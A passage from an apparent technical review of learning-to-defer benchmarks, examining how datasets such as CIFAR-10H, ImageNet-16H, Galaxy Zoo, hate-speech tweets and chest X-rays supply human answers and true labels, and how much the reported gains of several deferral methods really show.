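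Personal records also leave many gaps, since few people label a whole dataset. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022) used 4,374 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a US research hospital. Three radiologists from a group of 22 read each X-ray, so each radiologist read about 600 on average. The system chooses between a classifier and several radiologists, and its training requires an answer from every team member on every X-ray. Hemmer and colleagues tested four pairs of radiologists, each with more than 800 X-rays in common. They could not add a third radiologist to any pair because too few X-rays had been read by all three. They also tested teams of up to twenty simulated experts.

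Even when the readers can be identified, the source of the true label needs checking. Hemmer and colleagues report that a panel of three radiologists decided that label for each film. Mozannar and colleagues, using labels from the same collection, list its human expert as a "random annotator", which they define as a random one of the annotations behind the consensus. If a film's three readers were also its panel, the overlap between the two groups would be at its most serious, because only three people would have decided each label.

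### Whether the answers can be traced

Earlier researchers had used CIFAR-10H and Galaxy Zoo. Hemmer and colleagues chose the X-rays partly because, they write, CIFAR-10H provides only a distribution of human labels and Galaxy Zoo labels cannot be traced back to individual people. This matters most for systems like theirs that choose among several experts, because a system cannot learn that one worker is good at birds and another at trucks from only the total number of votes for each label.

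For CIFAR-10H, the objection applies to the pooled counts but not to the raw records. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset, *cifar10 h*, lists four further fields for each photograph: the annotators' ID numbers, their individual labels, their reaction times and the position of each answer in the sequence of trials. A researcher can therefore tell which annotator gave each answer and in what order.

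The raw records contain too few answers from each worker. Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people to label 200 photographs each, 20 from each category, and removed 14 who did badly on attention checks, which left 511,400 answers from 2,557 workers. A worker who is right 95% of the time makes ten mistakes in 200 answers. A training set with the usual 70% of those answers would include about seven of the mistakes, too few for a rejector to learn much about that worker.

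Any two workers also labeled few of the same photographs, about four if the photographs in each category were assigned at random. The raw CIFAR-10H records thus resolve the objection about identity, though it still applies to Galaxy Zoo. But each worker's record is too short, and overlaps too little with the others, for a system like that of Hemmer and colleagues. The records suit questions that can be studied by pooling thousands of short sessions, such as whether accuracy changes as people work.

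The table compares the main collections. The CIFAR-10H figures come from Peterson et al., who built the dataset, and the last entry in that row comes from TensorFlow's catalogue. The other rows follow the deferral papers by Mozannar et al., Hemmer et al., and Palomba et al. A dash marks a detail missing from those papers.

| Dataset | Items | Classes | Answers per item | Source of the true label | Annotators identifiable? |
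|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 photographs | 10 | 51 on average (47 to 63) | Original CIFAR-10 labels | Yes, in the raw records |
| ImageNet-16H | About 1,200 photographs, in four noise versions | 16 | — | Separate from the human answers | — |
| Galaxy Zoo, yes/no version | About 10,000 images | 2 | 30 | Majority of the same 30 votes | No |
| Hate-speech tweets | 24,783 tweets | 3 | Several | Consensus of the same votes | — |
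| NIH chest X-rays | 4,374 films | 2 for each of four findings | 3 | Panel of three radiologists | Yes, by ID number |

Two studies can use the same dataset but different kinds of expert. Mozannar and colleagues test their methods on the hate-speech tweets with a random annotator. Hemmer and colleagues use the same tweets but replace the annotators with 2 to 20 simulated experts, whose accuracy depends on the tweet's dialect.

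### Human answers with added mistakes

Some benchmarks start with real answers and then alter them. One reason is that dividing fifty competent workers into three groups and drawing one answer from each group produces three "experts" with nearly the same skills.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* tests a system that learns online, improving as cases arrive one at a time, and gets feedback only on whether the answer it chose was correct. The researchers pooled the CIFAR-10H annotations into three groups and treated each group as one expert, which answers with a random label from its group's votes on the photograph. They then added noise so that each expert was good at only four of the ten classes. One specializes in frogs, horses, ships and trucks, a second in aeroplanes, cars, birds and trucks, and the third in cars, birds, cats and deer, so none specializes in dogs.

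After this change, the experts were right on 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2% of photographs. Those figures are close to what a simple calculation predicts. An expert who is right on about 95% of photographs in four classes and guesses among ten labels in the other six would score

$$0.4\times 0.95+0.6\times 0.10=0.44.$$

The noise must therefore have removed nearly all human skill outside the chosen classes. On the same assumptions, such an expert makes 56 mistakes per 100 photographs, about 54 from the noise and two from the crowd workers.

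The researchers also made the classifier's task harder so that consulting an expert would be worthwhile. They gave it photographs with added visual noise, from a collection of corrupted images called CIFAR-10C, whereas the crowd workers had labelled the clean versions. Part of the human advantage in this experiment therefore comes from the workers having seen clearer images.

The system was right on 65.2% of photographs, compared with 61.5% for a simple baseline. The baseline used the classifier whenever its confidence was at least 50%, and otherwise picked one of the three experts at random. The system learned something about the experts. They were right on 58% to 80% of the photographs it sent them, but on only 35% to 43% of those the baseline sent them.

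That 3.7-point difference is not comparable with a gain over confidence comparison. The baseline included no step for finding the right expert, which is a serious disadvantage when each expert is almost useless on six classes. The learned system also deferred far more often, on about 95% of photographs compared with about 55% for the baseline.

Results like these belong between evidence from simulated experts and evidence from recorded annotators. Within its four good classes, each expert makes some real human mistakes, on photographs that people find difficult. But the researchers invented the large differences between classes that the system used to choose among experts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm can discover specialists from limited feedback, but almost no evidence about how much real crowd workers differ.

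For ImageNet-16H, researchers distorted the photographs before people labelled them. People made more mistakes than they would have on clear photographs, but they made those mistakes themselves, so the added noise does not make the benchmark a hybrid.

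## CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H: crowd workers naming everyday objects

CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H record people's answers when asked to name the object in a photograph, a task that needs no expertise. Neither dataset takes its true labels from these workers' answers, but both have other drawbacks as benchmarks. People do almost equally well on every type of object in CIFAR-10H, and ImageNet-16H contains only 1,200 photographs.

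### Collecting the answers

Peterson and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 photographs partly for their low resolution of 32 by 32 pixels. People make so few mistakes on sharp photographs that a modest number of answers would reveal little about those mistakes. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each photograph surrounded by the ten category names and clicked on one. They were told to be quick and accurate but had no time limit. Each worker labeled 200 photographs in about 15 minutes and was paid $1.50. After every 20 photographs, they were shown an obvious one as an attention check.

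*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reports that the average worker was right 94.87% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5.28 points between workers. If all workers were equally good, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points over 200 answers each. Workers therefore differ a good deal in skill or care.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues introduced ImageNet-16H in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They took 1,200 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, with 75 in each of 16 classes such as chair, clock, bear and bird. They made the photographs harder to recognize by adding phase noise. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and phase noise shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength. Outlines fade as the shifts grow. They made four versions of every photograph,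 with shifts between $-\omega$ and $\omega$ degrees and $\omega$ set to 80, 95, 110 and 125.

Each of 145 people classified 200 of the resulting 4,800 images and rated their confidence in every answer as low, medium or high. This produced 28,997 answers, at least six per image. Bary and colleagues report that the average participant was 85.93% accurate at $\omega=95$.

### Filling in the missing human answers

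In their 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10H, Mozannar and Sontag had no human answers for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so they split the 10,000 photographs that did have human answers into random halves, training on one half and testing on the other. They did this for ten random splits. For the human, they simulated an "average" worker by drawing one answer per photograph from the recorded votes. Over 100 runs, this simulated worker was right on 95.22% of photographs on average.

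Only 5,000 of the 55,000 training photographs had human answers, so they trained a network on those to predict whether the human would be wrong, then applied it to the other 50,000. A yes-or-no prediction was enough because the surrogate loss doesn't depend on which label the human chose. They then trained the classifier and rejector together on all 55,000 photographs.

Ten of every eleven training examples therefore used a program's guess about the human instead of a recorded answer. The program had few human mistakes to learn from, because a human who is right 95.22% of the time gets only about 240 of 5,000 photographs wrong.

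Mozannar and Sontag also tried a simpler two-step version. They trained the network on the 50,000 photographs without human answers, then fine-tuned it to defer using the 5,000 with human answers. For confidence comparison, they trained a classifier on the 50,000 and a separate model of the human on the 5,000. The table gives their results in percent. The last column is calculated from the other three.

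| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on images it kept | Human accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-optimized, predicted human errors | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| Team-optimized, two steps | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 | 92.8 |
| Confidence comparison | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 | 91.2 |

Team-optimized training beat confidence comparison by 1.20 points, well above the variation of 0.25 to 0.40 points that Mozannar and Sontag report for the two methods. But confidence comparison did slightly worse than sending every photograph to the human, who scored 95.22%. Team-optimized training was 1.07 points more accurate than the human alone.

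The gain also took a lot of human work. The team-optimized system deferred on 48% of photographs, compared with 21% for confidence comparison. For every 10,000 photographs, it used about 2,780 more human answers to get 120 more photographs right, or about 23 extra answers for each additional correct photograph. The experiment did not compare the methods at equal coverage, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the human had less time.

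The two-step version achieved 0.94 points of the 1.20-point gain. Its first step was in effect ordinary classifier training without human answers, so the human's mistakes mattered only during fine-tuning. Most of the gain therefore did not require adapting the classifier to the human from the start. Some of it may come from a better deferral rule.

### Cats and horses

The human is least accurate on cats, at 91.0%, and most accurate on horses, at 97.8%, a gap of about seven points. Even on horses, deferring to the human would improve the system only slightly. If a classifier gets 95% of horses right, deferring every horse to the human would correct a net 2.8 horses in a hundred. Horses make up a tenth of the collection, so system accuracy would rise by 0.28 points. Team-optimized training could add to this only if the classifier became better at the other nine classes once it no longer had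 to recognize horses. A large network that can already fit its training data would probably improve little from having one fewer class to learn.

Specializing by class is also circular. To send images of horses to the human, the rejector has to recognize horses, and if the system can do that, the human's label adds little.

Differences between photographs of the same class are more promising, because a rejector can detect that a photograph is blurred without identifying what it shows. But people also find many of these photographs difficult. In all three systems, the human was right on 91% to 93% of the deferred photographs, compared with 95% overall.

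People and classifiers still make different mistakes, and another way of combining them gives an idea of how much that is worth. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, merged the two answers instead of choosing between them. Their method uses the human's confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each answer for each true label. If the human answers $i$, the merged probability of label $j$ is proportional to

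$$\phi_{ij}\,p_j(x),$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is how often people answer $i$ when the truth is $j$, and $p_j(x)$ is the classifier's probability for $j$ after a correction for overconfidence. In one of their examples, the human mistook a bear for a dog, the classifier gave "bear" a probability of 0.78, and the merged probability of "bear" was still 0.74.

On CIFAR-10H, the human alone was wrong on 4.62% of photographs, the classifier alone on 6.10% and the merged answer on 2.85%. Mozannar and Sontag's best deferral system was wrong on 3.71%. Merging requires a human answer for every photograph, yet its error rate was less than one percentage point lower than deferral's. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ.

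### What the noise levels can vary

Testers can vary how accurate people are by choosing the noise level in ImageNet-16H. All four versions show the same photographs, so differences between noise levels are not due to subject matter. Steyvers and colleagues merged human and machine answers much as Kerrigan and colleagues did. The merged answers' accuracy, averaged over five classifiers, fell from 93.3% at the lowest noise level to 74.8% at the highest.

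The tester can also change whether the person or the classifier is more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues retrained each classifier on noisy images for up to ten passes through the data. At high noise levels, some of the retrained classifiers were more accurate than people, while others remained less accurate. In 320 comparisons, a person paired with a classifier outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only when the person and the classifier had similar accuracy. Deferral probably has a similar limit, because if either the person or the classifier is much better on nearly every image, the best rule is to let the better one answer almost everything.

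The size of this range depends on how strongly human and machine judgments are correlated. At the lowest noise level, Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and about 0.7 between two people. The lower correlation between person and classifier is encouraging for deferral, because a second party is most useful when it fails on different images.

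Finally, the tester can show the two parties different versions of a photograph. Bary and colleagues used human answers to photographs distorted at $\omega=95$ but gave their classifiers the undistorted originals. The classifiers were right on 97.5% to 99.1% of them, so there was little to gain from deferring to people, who were right on 86%. The online-learning experiment with altered CIFAR-10H experts gave the clearer images to the human side instead. Both results partly measure the value of seeing a clearer image.

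When a classifier is trained on several noise levels at once, all four versions of a photograph should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the classifier may be tested on a photograph it has already seen with less noise.

### Estimating whether the human will be right

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) uses both collections to test a new surrogate loss, meant to improve the system's estimate of the human's chance of being right. The 2020 surrogate estimates this chance poorly. An organization could use such an estimate to decide which deferred cases need a second opinion.

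Under that surrogate, the estimate is $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, where $p_\perp$ is the share of the "defer" output. In the earlier X-ray example, a share of 0.46 gives the correct estimate of 85%. If an overconfident network raises the share to 0.60, the estimate becomes 150%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) illustrate the problem in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* with a task that has two labels, a classifier that can only guess and a human who is never wrong. The ideal shares are then a quarter for each label and a half for deferral, so any deferral share above a half gives an impossible estimate of more than 100%.

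Verma and Nalisnick blamed the softmax. Cao and colleagues proved that the cause is symmetry: the 2020 loss treats "defer" as just another label. But the label probabilities have to sum to one, whereas the human's accuracy is a separate number that can be anything from zero to one. The new loss therefore uses an ordinary softmax for the labels and a different formula for the human. If $g_k$ is the network's score for label $k$ and $g_\perp$ is its score for deferral, the estimated chance that the human is right is

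$$q_\perp=\frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp}+\sum_k e^{g_k}-\max_k e^{g_k}}.$$

This can never exceed one. If the deferral score equals the highest label score, $q_\perp$ equals that label's probability, so choosing the highest score still means choosing the party more likely to be right.

For CIFAR-10H, Cao and colleagues trained a network on the fully labelled CIFAR-10 dataset and then used the human answers to train only its last layer. For ImageNet-16H, they trained a linear layer on features from an existing network. This avoids inventing human answers for tens of thousands of images, but most of each network was never trained on the real ones. The table shows system accuracy and coverage in percent, averaged over five trials. The symmetric one-vs-all loss treats deferral like any other label.

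| Loss | CIFAR-10H accuracy | CIFAR-10H coverage | ImageNet-16H accuracy, ω = 80 | ImageNet-16H coverage, ω = 80 | ImageNet-16H accuracy, ω = 95 | ImageNet-16H coverage, ω = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 surrogate | 96.18 | 41.28 | 89.37 | 22.59 | 84.92 | 26.41 |
| Symmetric one-vs-all | 95.70 | 37.08 | 89.52 | 21.88 | 84.85 | 23.08 |
| One-vs-all of 2022 | 96.00 | 92.75 | 89.64 | 25.86 | 85.83 | 21.56 |
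| Asymmetric softmax | 96.35 | 94.20 | 92.06 | 37.32 | 87.41 | 39.48 |

Cao and colleagues did not test confidence comparison or selective prediction, so their results rank surrogate losses but do not measure a gain from team-optimized training.

On CIFAR-10H, accuracy varied by only 0.65 points while coverage ranged from 37% to 94%. The asymmetric softmax consulted the human on about one photograph in 17, and the 2020 surrogate on about ten in 17. A good network and an average crowd worker are about equally reliable on these photographs, so the choice of method affects human time much more than accuracy.

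The asymmetric softmax also estimated the human's accuracy better than the 2020 surrogate did. Cao and colleagues grouped images with similar estimates and measured the average gap between the human's estimated and actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, the gap was 6.6 points for the 2020 surrogate and 0.9 for the asymmetric softmax. On ImageNet-16H at $\omega=95$, the gaps were 22.9 and 8.1 points.

Cao and colleagues also limited how often each system could defer and let the classifier answer the remaining images. With a deferral limit of 10%, the error of the 2020 surrogate on CIFAR-10H rose from 3.8% to 50.3%. The classifier must then have been wrong on at least 95% of the images it took over, whereas random guessing among ten classes would be wrong on only 90%. A network trained on all of CIFAR-10 should do far better. The calculation may have counted images as errors whenever "defer" still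 had the highest score, so these figures are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform when human help is limited.

### How much 240 photographs can show

If a tester holds out a fifth of ImageNet-16H, the test set has 240 photographs at each noise level. A single photograph is then worth 0.42 points of accuracy. For a system that is right on 87% of images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87\times 0.13}{240}}\approx 0.022,$$

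or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 91%.

Comparing two systems on the same photographs is somewhat more precise, because photographs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If one system is right and the other wrong on 10% of the photographs, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.10/240}$, about 2.0 points. On a single split, a difference of less than 4 points could easily be due to chance.

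Repeating the test on new random splits helps less than it appears to, because all the splits draw on the same 1,200 photographs. Under the same assumption, averaging over five splits reduces the error of a difference to about 1.2 points, and no number of splits would reduce it below about 0.9.

By this standard, several differences between the losses are too small to be meaningful. At $\omega=95$, the asymmetric softmax led the 2022 one-vs-all loss by 1.6 points, which is within the error. Its other leads on ImageNet-16H, between 2.4 and 2.7 points, are borderline. It led at both noise levels, but both tests used the same photographs, so neither result independently confirms the other. The three older losses differed from one another by at most a point, too little to rank them. The asymmetric softmax's lead in coverage, between 11 and 18 points, is too large for the size of the test set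 to explain.

The results also do not establish that any of the four systems was more accurate than asking a person every time. At $\omega=95$, the average participant was right on 85.93% of images. The systems trained with the three older losses scored slightly lower, and the one trained with the asymmetric softmax scored 1.5 points higher.

The 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10H provides stronger evidence. Each of its test sets had 5,000 photographs, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points at 96% accuracy, so the gain of 1.20 points is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

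### Deferral without training

Bary and colleagues question whether deferral needs to be learned. Their method uses conformal prediction to turn an existing classifier's output into a list of plausible labels. It uses 1,000 photographs with known labels to set a threshold so that the list contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 99%. If the list has only one label, the system uses that label. Otherwise, it defers to a person.

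The method chooses that person using only the labels on the list. If the list is "cat" and "dog", it calculates each worker's accuracy on past answers where both the answer and the true label were cat or dog. A worker who often confuses ships with trucks can still be the best choice for this photograph. Workers can be added or removed without retraining, but adding one requires a record of that worker's past answers.

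On CIFAR-10H, this experiment used individual workers instead of pooled votes. The best accuracy was 99.57%, compared with about 96% for the trained systems with an average worker. Most of the difference comes from choosing which worker to ask. The same classifier was right on 92.39% of photographs on its own, and asking a random worker when the list had several labels raised accuracy to 96.91%. Asking the most accurate worker instead gave 99.03%, and choosing the worker according to the labels on the list raised this to 99.57%. Without any classifier, assigning every photograph to the most accurate of the workers who had labelled it gave 98.95%.

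So the system had about fifty people to choose from for each photograph, which few employers could offer. In its best result, it deferred on 63% of photographs. Bary and colleagues chose the probability setting that gave the highest accuracy, and their main experiment used everything known about each worker except the answer being tested. When they reduced each worker's record to about 15 answers per class, the method could do worse than always relying on the most accurate worker.

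Its improvements on ImageNet-16H are very small in absolute terms. Bary and colleagues set aside 1,000 photographs, which left 200 for each test. The best classifier improved from 99.14% to 99.40%, or half a photograph per test. A weaker classifier improved by 1.05 points, or two photographs. Bary and colleagues report strong statistical significance for the weaker classifier's improvement, but they tested across 40 splits of the same 1,200 photographs, so each photograph appeared in nearly seven tests on average. Significance tests that treat the splits as independent overstate the certainty.

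The original comparison included simpler ways of choosing a worker but no trained deferral system. A revised version adds four trained methods on CIFAR-10H. These methods need human answers for their training images, so Bary and colleagues generated the answers from confusion matrices. If a person has mistaken 5% of cats for dogs, the generated "human" calls each cat in the training set a dog with 5% probability. The revised experiments also give each expert a record of 800 answers, four times as many as any worker provided, so these experts cannot be individual CIFAR-10H workers.

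The error rates in such training data may come from people, but the individual mistakes are simulated, and a sharp photograph of a cat has the same chance of a wrong answer as a blurred one. This removes the main advantage of trained deferral, which Bary and colleagues describe as the ability to learn differences between cases within a class. Their method ignores those differences, so simulated mistakes don't put it at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore can't show whether training would be worthwhile with real answers for every training image. Mozannar and Sontag's predicted answers were also artificial, but they depended on the photograph itself, so their system could have learned that people do worse on blurred cats.

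## Galaxy Zoo and hate-speech tweets: votes that also define the truth

In Galaxy Zoo and a widely used set of hate-speech tweets, the true labels come from the same votes that supply the human's answers, so a human "error" is a vote against the majority. This is not the case in CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. Okati and colleagues chose these two vote-labeled collections because they found hardly any other fairly large public datasets with several people's answers for each item.

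### Galaxies sorted by volunteers

Galaxy Zoo is a website where members of the public sort galaxies by shape. Astronomers use the shapes to study how galaxies form, but the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed far more galaxies than they could inspect themselves. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes the first phase, which covered 893,212 objects. Volunteers read a short tutorial and had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly before they could start. For each image they clicked one of six buttons: elliptical, three kinds of spiral, merger, and "star or don't know".

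The founders had hoped for five classifications of each galaxy within three years, according to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), a history of the project. The site opened in July 2007, and by the following April more than 100,000 volunteers had classified each galaxy 38 times on average. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) presents a second phase, which asked about finer features of 304,122 galaxies.

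Galaxy Zoo's database recorded who gave each answer and when. But the public catalogue from the first phase gives only weighted vote counts for each galaxy, according to *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011).

Deferral researchers have used small samples of these galaxies and simplified the question in different ways. Okati and colleagues ask whether a galaxy is a spiral or an "early type", a group that includes the ellipticals, while Palomba and colleagues ask whether it is smooth. Results from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when they are labelled "Galaxy Zoo".

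### Tweets sorted by paid coders

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive. They started with a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech and found 33,458 Twitter users who had tweeted them. They then randomly sampled about 25,000 of those users' tweets that contained a listed term.

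Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Their instructions defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. They were also told to consider the context, and that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

At least three people labelled each tweet, and the majority vote became its label. Some tweets had no majority and got no label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets. The released file has 24,783, as TensorFlow's *hate speech offensive* shows, and deferral papers use that number. The preview on Hugging Face's *hate speech offensive* page shows three to nine coders per tweet and the number of votes for each class, but does not identify the coders.

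The first two columns of figures below come from Davidson and colleagues. The last is calculated from those two, assuming every tweet had exactly three votes.

| Majority label | Share of tweets | Share with a unanimous vote for this label | Chance that a random one of the coders agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 75% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% | 90% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 90% |

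By this measure, people are about 15 points less accurate on hate speech than on other tweets, roughly twice the gap between the easiest and hardest classes in CIFAR-10H. A rejector could use that difference, although hate speech makes up only a twentieth of the tweets. It's less clear that the coders actually make more mistakes on hate speech.

### A misread galaxy and a contested tweet

Whether a galaxy has spiral arms doesn't depend on what volunteers think, so their votes can be checked. Lintott and colleagues compared the votes with classifications by professional astronomers and found better than 90% agreement in most cases. But they mainly compared galaxies on which at least 80% of the weighted votes agreed, and only about 36% of all the galaxies reached that level. They dropped this requirement for a set of 15,729 galaxies that astronomers had classed as elliptical, and about a tenth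 of those did not get a majority of the weighted votes for "elliptical".

Deferral benchmarks label every galaxy by simple majority, including the contested ones, so some labels are probably wrong. Some of these errors are systematic. Volunteers tended to call small or faint galaxies elliptical when they could see no arms. The instructions never mentioned disks, so volunteers often classified galaxies with a visible disk as elliptical, which astronomers would not have done. Lintott and colleagues gave more weight to volunteers who often agreed with the others, but warned that this favours the majority and that "people can agree on a wrong classification".

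A volunteer who notices faint spiral arms that most people miss therefore counts as wrong in the benchmark. A sharper image could show that this volunteer was right, so human error still has a clear meaning for galaxies, even if the benchmark sometimes attributes it to the wrong person.

A sharper image can help settle a galaxy's shape, but no equivalent exists for deciding whether a tweet is hate speech, which Davidson and colleagues note has no formal definition. Still, some of the coders' disagreements look like slips. In one case, the majority marked a tweet protesting a sports team's racist name as hate speech, probably because they skimmed it and saw the name. Coders also missed a hateful tweet that contained no slur, but the classifier caught it.

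Other disagreements are harder to call mistakes. The coders tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. A coder who marked sexist abuse as hate speech would often have been outvoted, even though the written definition covers insults aimed at any group.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that disagreement about hate speech often reflects differences between demographic groups or political parties rather than carelessness. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tested 170 annotators and found that characteristics such as age and personality were related to how they labelled hate speech.

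Suppose one coder in five belongs to the group that a tweet attacks. All the coders from that group call it hate speech, and everyone else calls it offensive. Among three randomly chosen coders, "hate speech" wins a majority only about 10% of the time. Otherwise the label is "offensive", and any coder from the targeted group is counted as wrong. With 30 votes, the label would almost certainly be "offensive", because more votes only give a more precise estimate of which group is larger.

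Because the votes also define the truth, the rejector for the tweets in effect learns to estimate the chance that a coder will agree with most other coders. That chance is lower for contested tweets, which counts against sending them to a person. A platform might want the opposite, since a tweet that divides people is a natural candidate for human judgment. The classifier learns from majority labels and can outscore a thoughtful coder simply by matching the majority more often. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, on subjective tasks, scoring a model against majority labels instead of individual people's answers overstates its performance.

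The majority vote is still a reasonable target for some purposes. A platform enforcing a written policy wants consistent decisions, and a lone dissenter among three coders may have misread the tweet. But researchers can't tell from the tweet file whether a dissenter misread the tweet or disagreed with the other coders, because the file has few votes per tweet and no coder identities. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes modelling each annotator separately to preserve minority views, which requires knowing who gave each answer.

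### Putting a price on the human's answer

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, compared separate training (which they call "fixed") with team-optimized training ("joint") for two kinds of system. They penalized each system by $c$ every time it asked a person, so it had to balance accuracy against human time.

The simpler kind has a classifier and a rejector, like the systems described so far. Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's probabilities and $m$ for the human's answer, as a list with a one for the chosen label and zeros elsewhere. During joint training the rejector's output $r(x)$ can take any value between zero and one, and the loss is

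$$\ell\big(y,\;r(x)\,m+(1-r(x))\,h(x)\big)+c\,r(x).$$

The first term blends the two answers and measures how well the blend predicts the true label $y$, using a standard loss $\ell$ such as cross-entropy. The second term is a penalty for asking the human. Wilder and colleagues first tried summing separate losses for the human and the classifier, but training was often unstable.

The blend concentrates the classifier's training on the cases it will keep. For a galaxy that the human classifies correctly, raising the classifier's probability for the true label from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces the cross-entropy by 0.06 if $r(x)=0.9$, and by 0.90, about 14 times as much, if $r(x)=0.1$.

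In use, the system asks only when $r(x)$ is larger than $(1-r(x))$ times the classifier's highest probability. With $r(x)=0.4$, it would ask if the classifier were 50% confident (0.4 against 0.30) but not if it were 90% confident (0.4 against 0.54).

The second kind of system calculates the value of information, which is how much the human's answer is expected to improve the decision. It uses three networks. One predicts the label from the image, one predicts what the human will say, and one predicts the label from the image and the human's answer together. Suppose the first network gives a 70% chance that a galaxy is elliptical, and the second gives a 70% chance that the human will say "elliptical". The third gives a 90% chance that the galaxy is elliptical if the human says "elliptical", and about a 77% chance that it is spiral if the human says "spiral". Asking raises the expected accuracy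 from 70% to $0.7\times0.90+0.3\times0.77\approx 86\%$, so the system asks the human when the penalty for asking is below 0.16.

In the fixed version, each of the three networks learns its own task. The joint version replaces the hard choices in this calculation with smooth ones, so all three networks can be trained together on the team's loss. The system may overrule the person it has asked, so this is not quite deferral. The classifier-and-rejector systems adopt the human's answer, which Wilder and colleagues found worked better for those systems.

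### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues trained on 10,000 Galaxy Zoo galaxies and tested on 4,000, with five classes. The true label was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers, and the human answer was one volunteer's label. With that many votes, including the chosen volunteer's own vote in the consensus hardly affects the measured accuracy. The networks were given visual features that earlier researchers had extracted, not the images themselves.

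The second task used microscope slides from CAMELYON16, a competition to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A pathologist with unlimited time, rather than a vote, provided the true label for each slide, and the human answer came from a panel of pathologists working under realistic time pressure. A human error therefore means that a hurried pathologist disagreed with an unhurried one, which is closer to what people usually mean by a mistake.

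Only 127 slides had answers from the panel. Wilder and colleagues used another 270 for preliminary training. A large image network first estimated the chance of cancer in small patches of each slide to produce a heat map. The systems compared then used features of that map, such as the size of the largest suspicious region.

The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss of the value-of-information systems, as a percentage of the fixed system's loss. Total loss is the classification error plus the cost of asking. Wilder and colleagues varied the cost of asking from 0 to 0.2 and reported the smallest, average and largest reductions. A negative number means joint training did worse. "Unequal costs" means a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

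| Task | Layers | Hidden units | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 | – | 21.8 | 38.9 | 73.3 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 50 | 2.13 | 9.02 | 14.0 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 100 | −1.05 | 8.89 | 13.5 |
| CAMELYON16 | 1 | – | −3.10 | 4.51 | 10.4 |
| CAMELYON16, unequal costs | 1 | – | −1.26 | 5.13 | 15.2 |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 20 | 0.30 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| CAMELYON16, unequal costs | 2 | 20 | −0.80 | 1.91 | 4.85 |
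| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
| CAMELYON16, unequal costs | 2 | 50 | −0.67 | 1.70 | 2.28 |

The paper's text describes the results more favourably than this table does. It gives the reduction for two-layer networks on Galaxy Zoo as 10–15%, but the averages in the table are about 9% and the individual results range from −1% to 14%. The text also states that joint training matched or beat fixed training throughout, but in five of the nine rows it did worse at one or more costs, by at most about 3%.

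One entry in the table also looks odd. For CAMELYON16 with 50 hidden units and equal costs, the average reduction is 0.03% and the largest is 2.31%. If no reduction was negative, an average that low would require at least 77 different costs, with almost no effect at nearly all of them. The 0.03 may be a misprint.

### What a 73% reduction means

The reductions are percentages of a loss that was often small to begin with, so a 73% reduction does not mean a gain of 73 points in accuracy. If asking adds nothing to the loss, the loss is just the error rate. If the fixed one-layer system were then wrong on 10% of galaxies, a 73.3% reduction would leave an error rate of 2.7% and raise accuracy from 90% to 97.3%, a gain of 7.3 points. With a starting error rate of 6%, the gain would be 4.4 points.

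The gain was much smaller for the two-layer systems. Their losses on Galaxy Zoo were roughly 0.03 to 0.04 in the published graphs. A 9% cut from 0.04 is 0.0036. If asking adds nothing to the loss, that is about a third of a percentage point, or about 14 galaxies out of 4,000.

When each deferral to a person adds a penalty to the loss, a reduction in loss may come partly from deferring less often rather than from better accuracy. If a system is wrong on 4% of cases and defers on 20% of all cases, with a penalty of 0.1 per deferral, its loss is $0.04+0.02=0.06$. If it learns to defer on only 10% and makes just as many errors, its loss falls to 0.05, a 17% reduction with no change in accuracy. Saving people's time is a real benefit, but it differs from the gain in system accuracy that most deferral papers report.

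### Small networks and unequal errors

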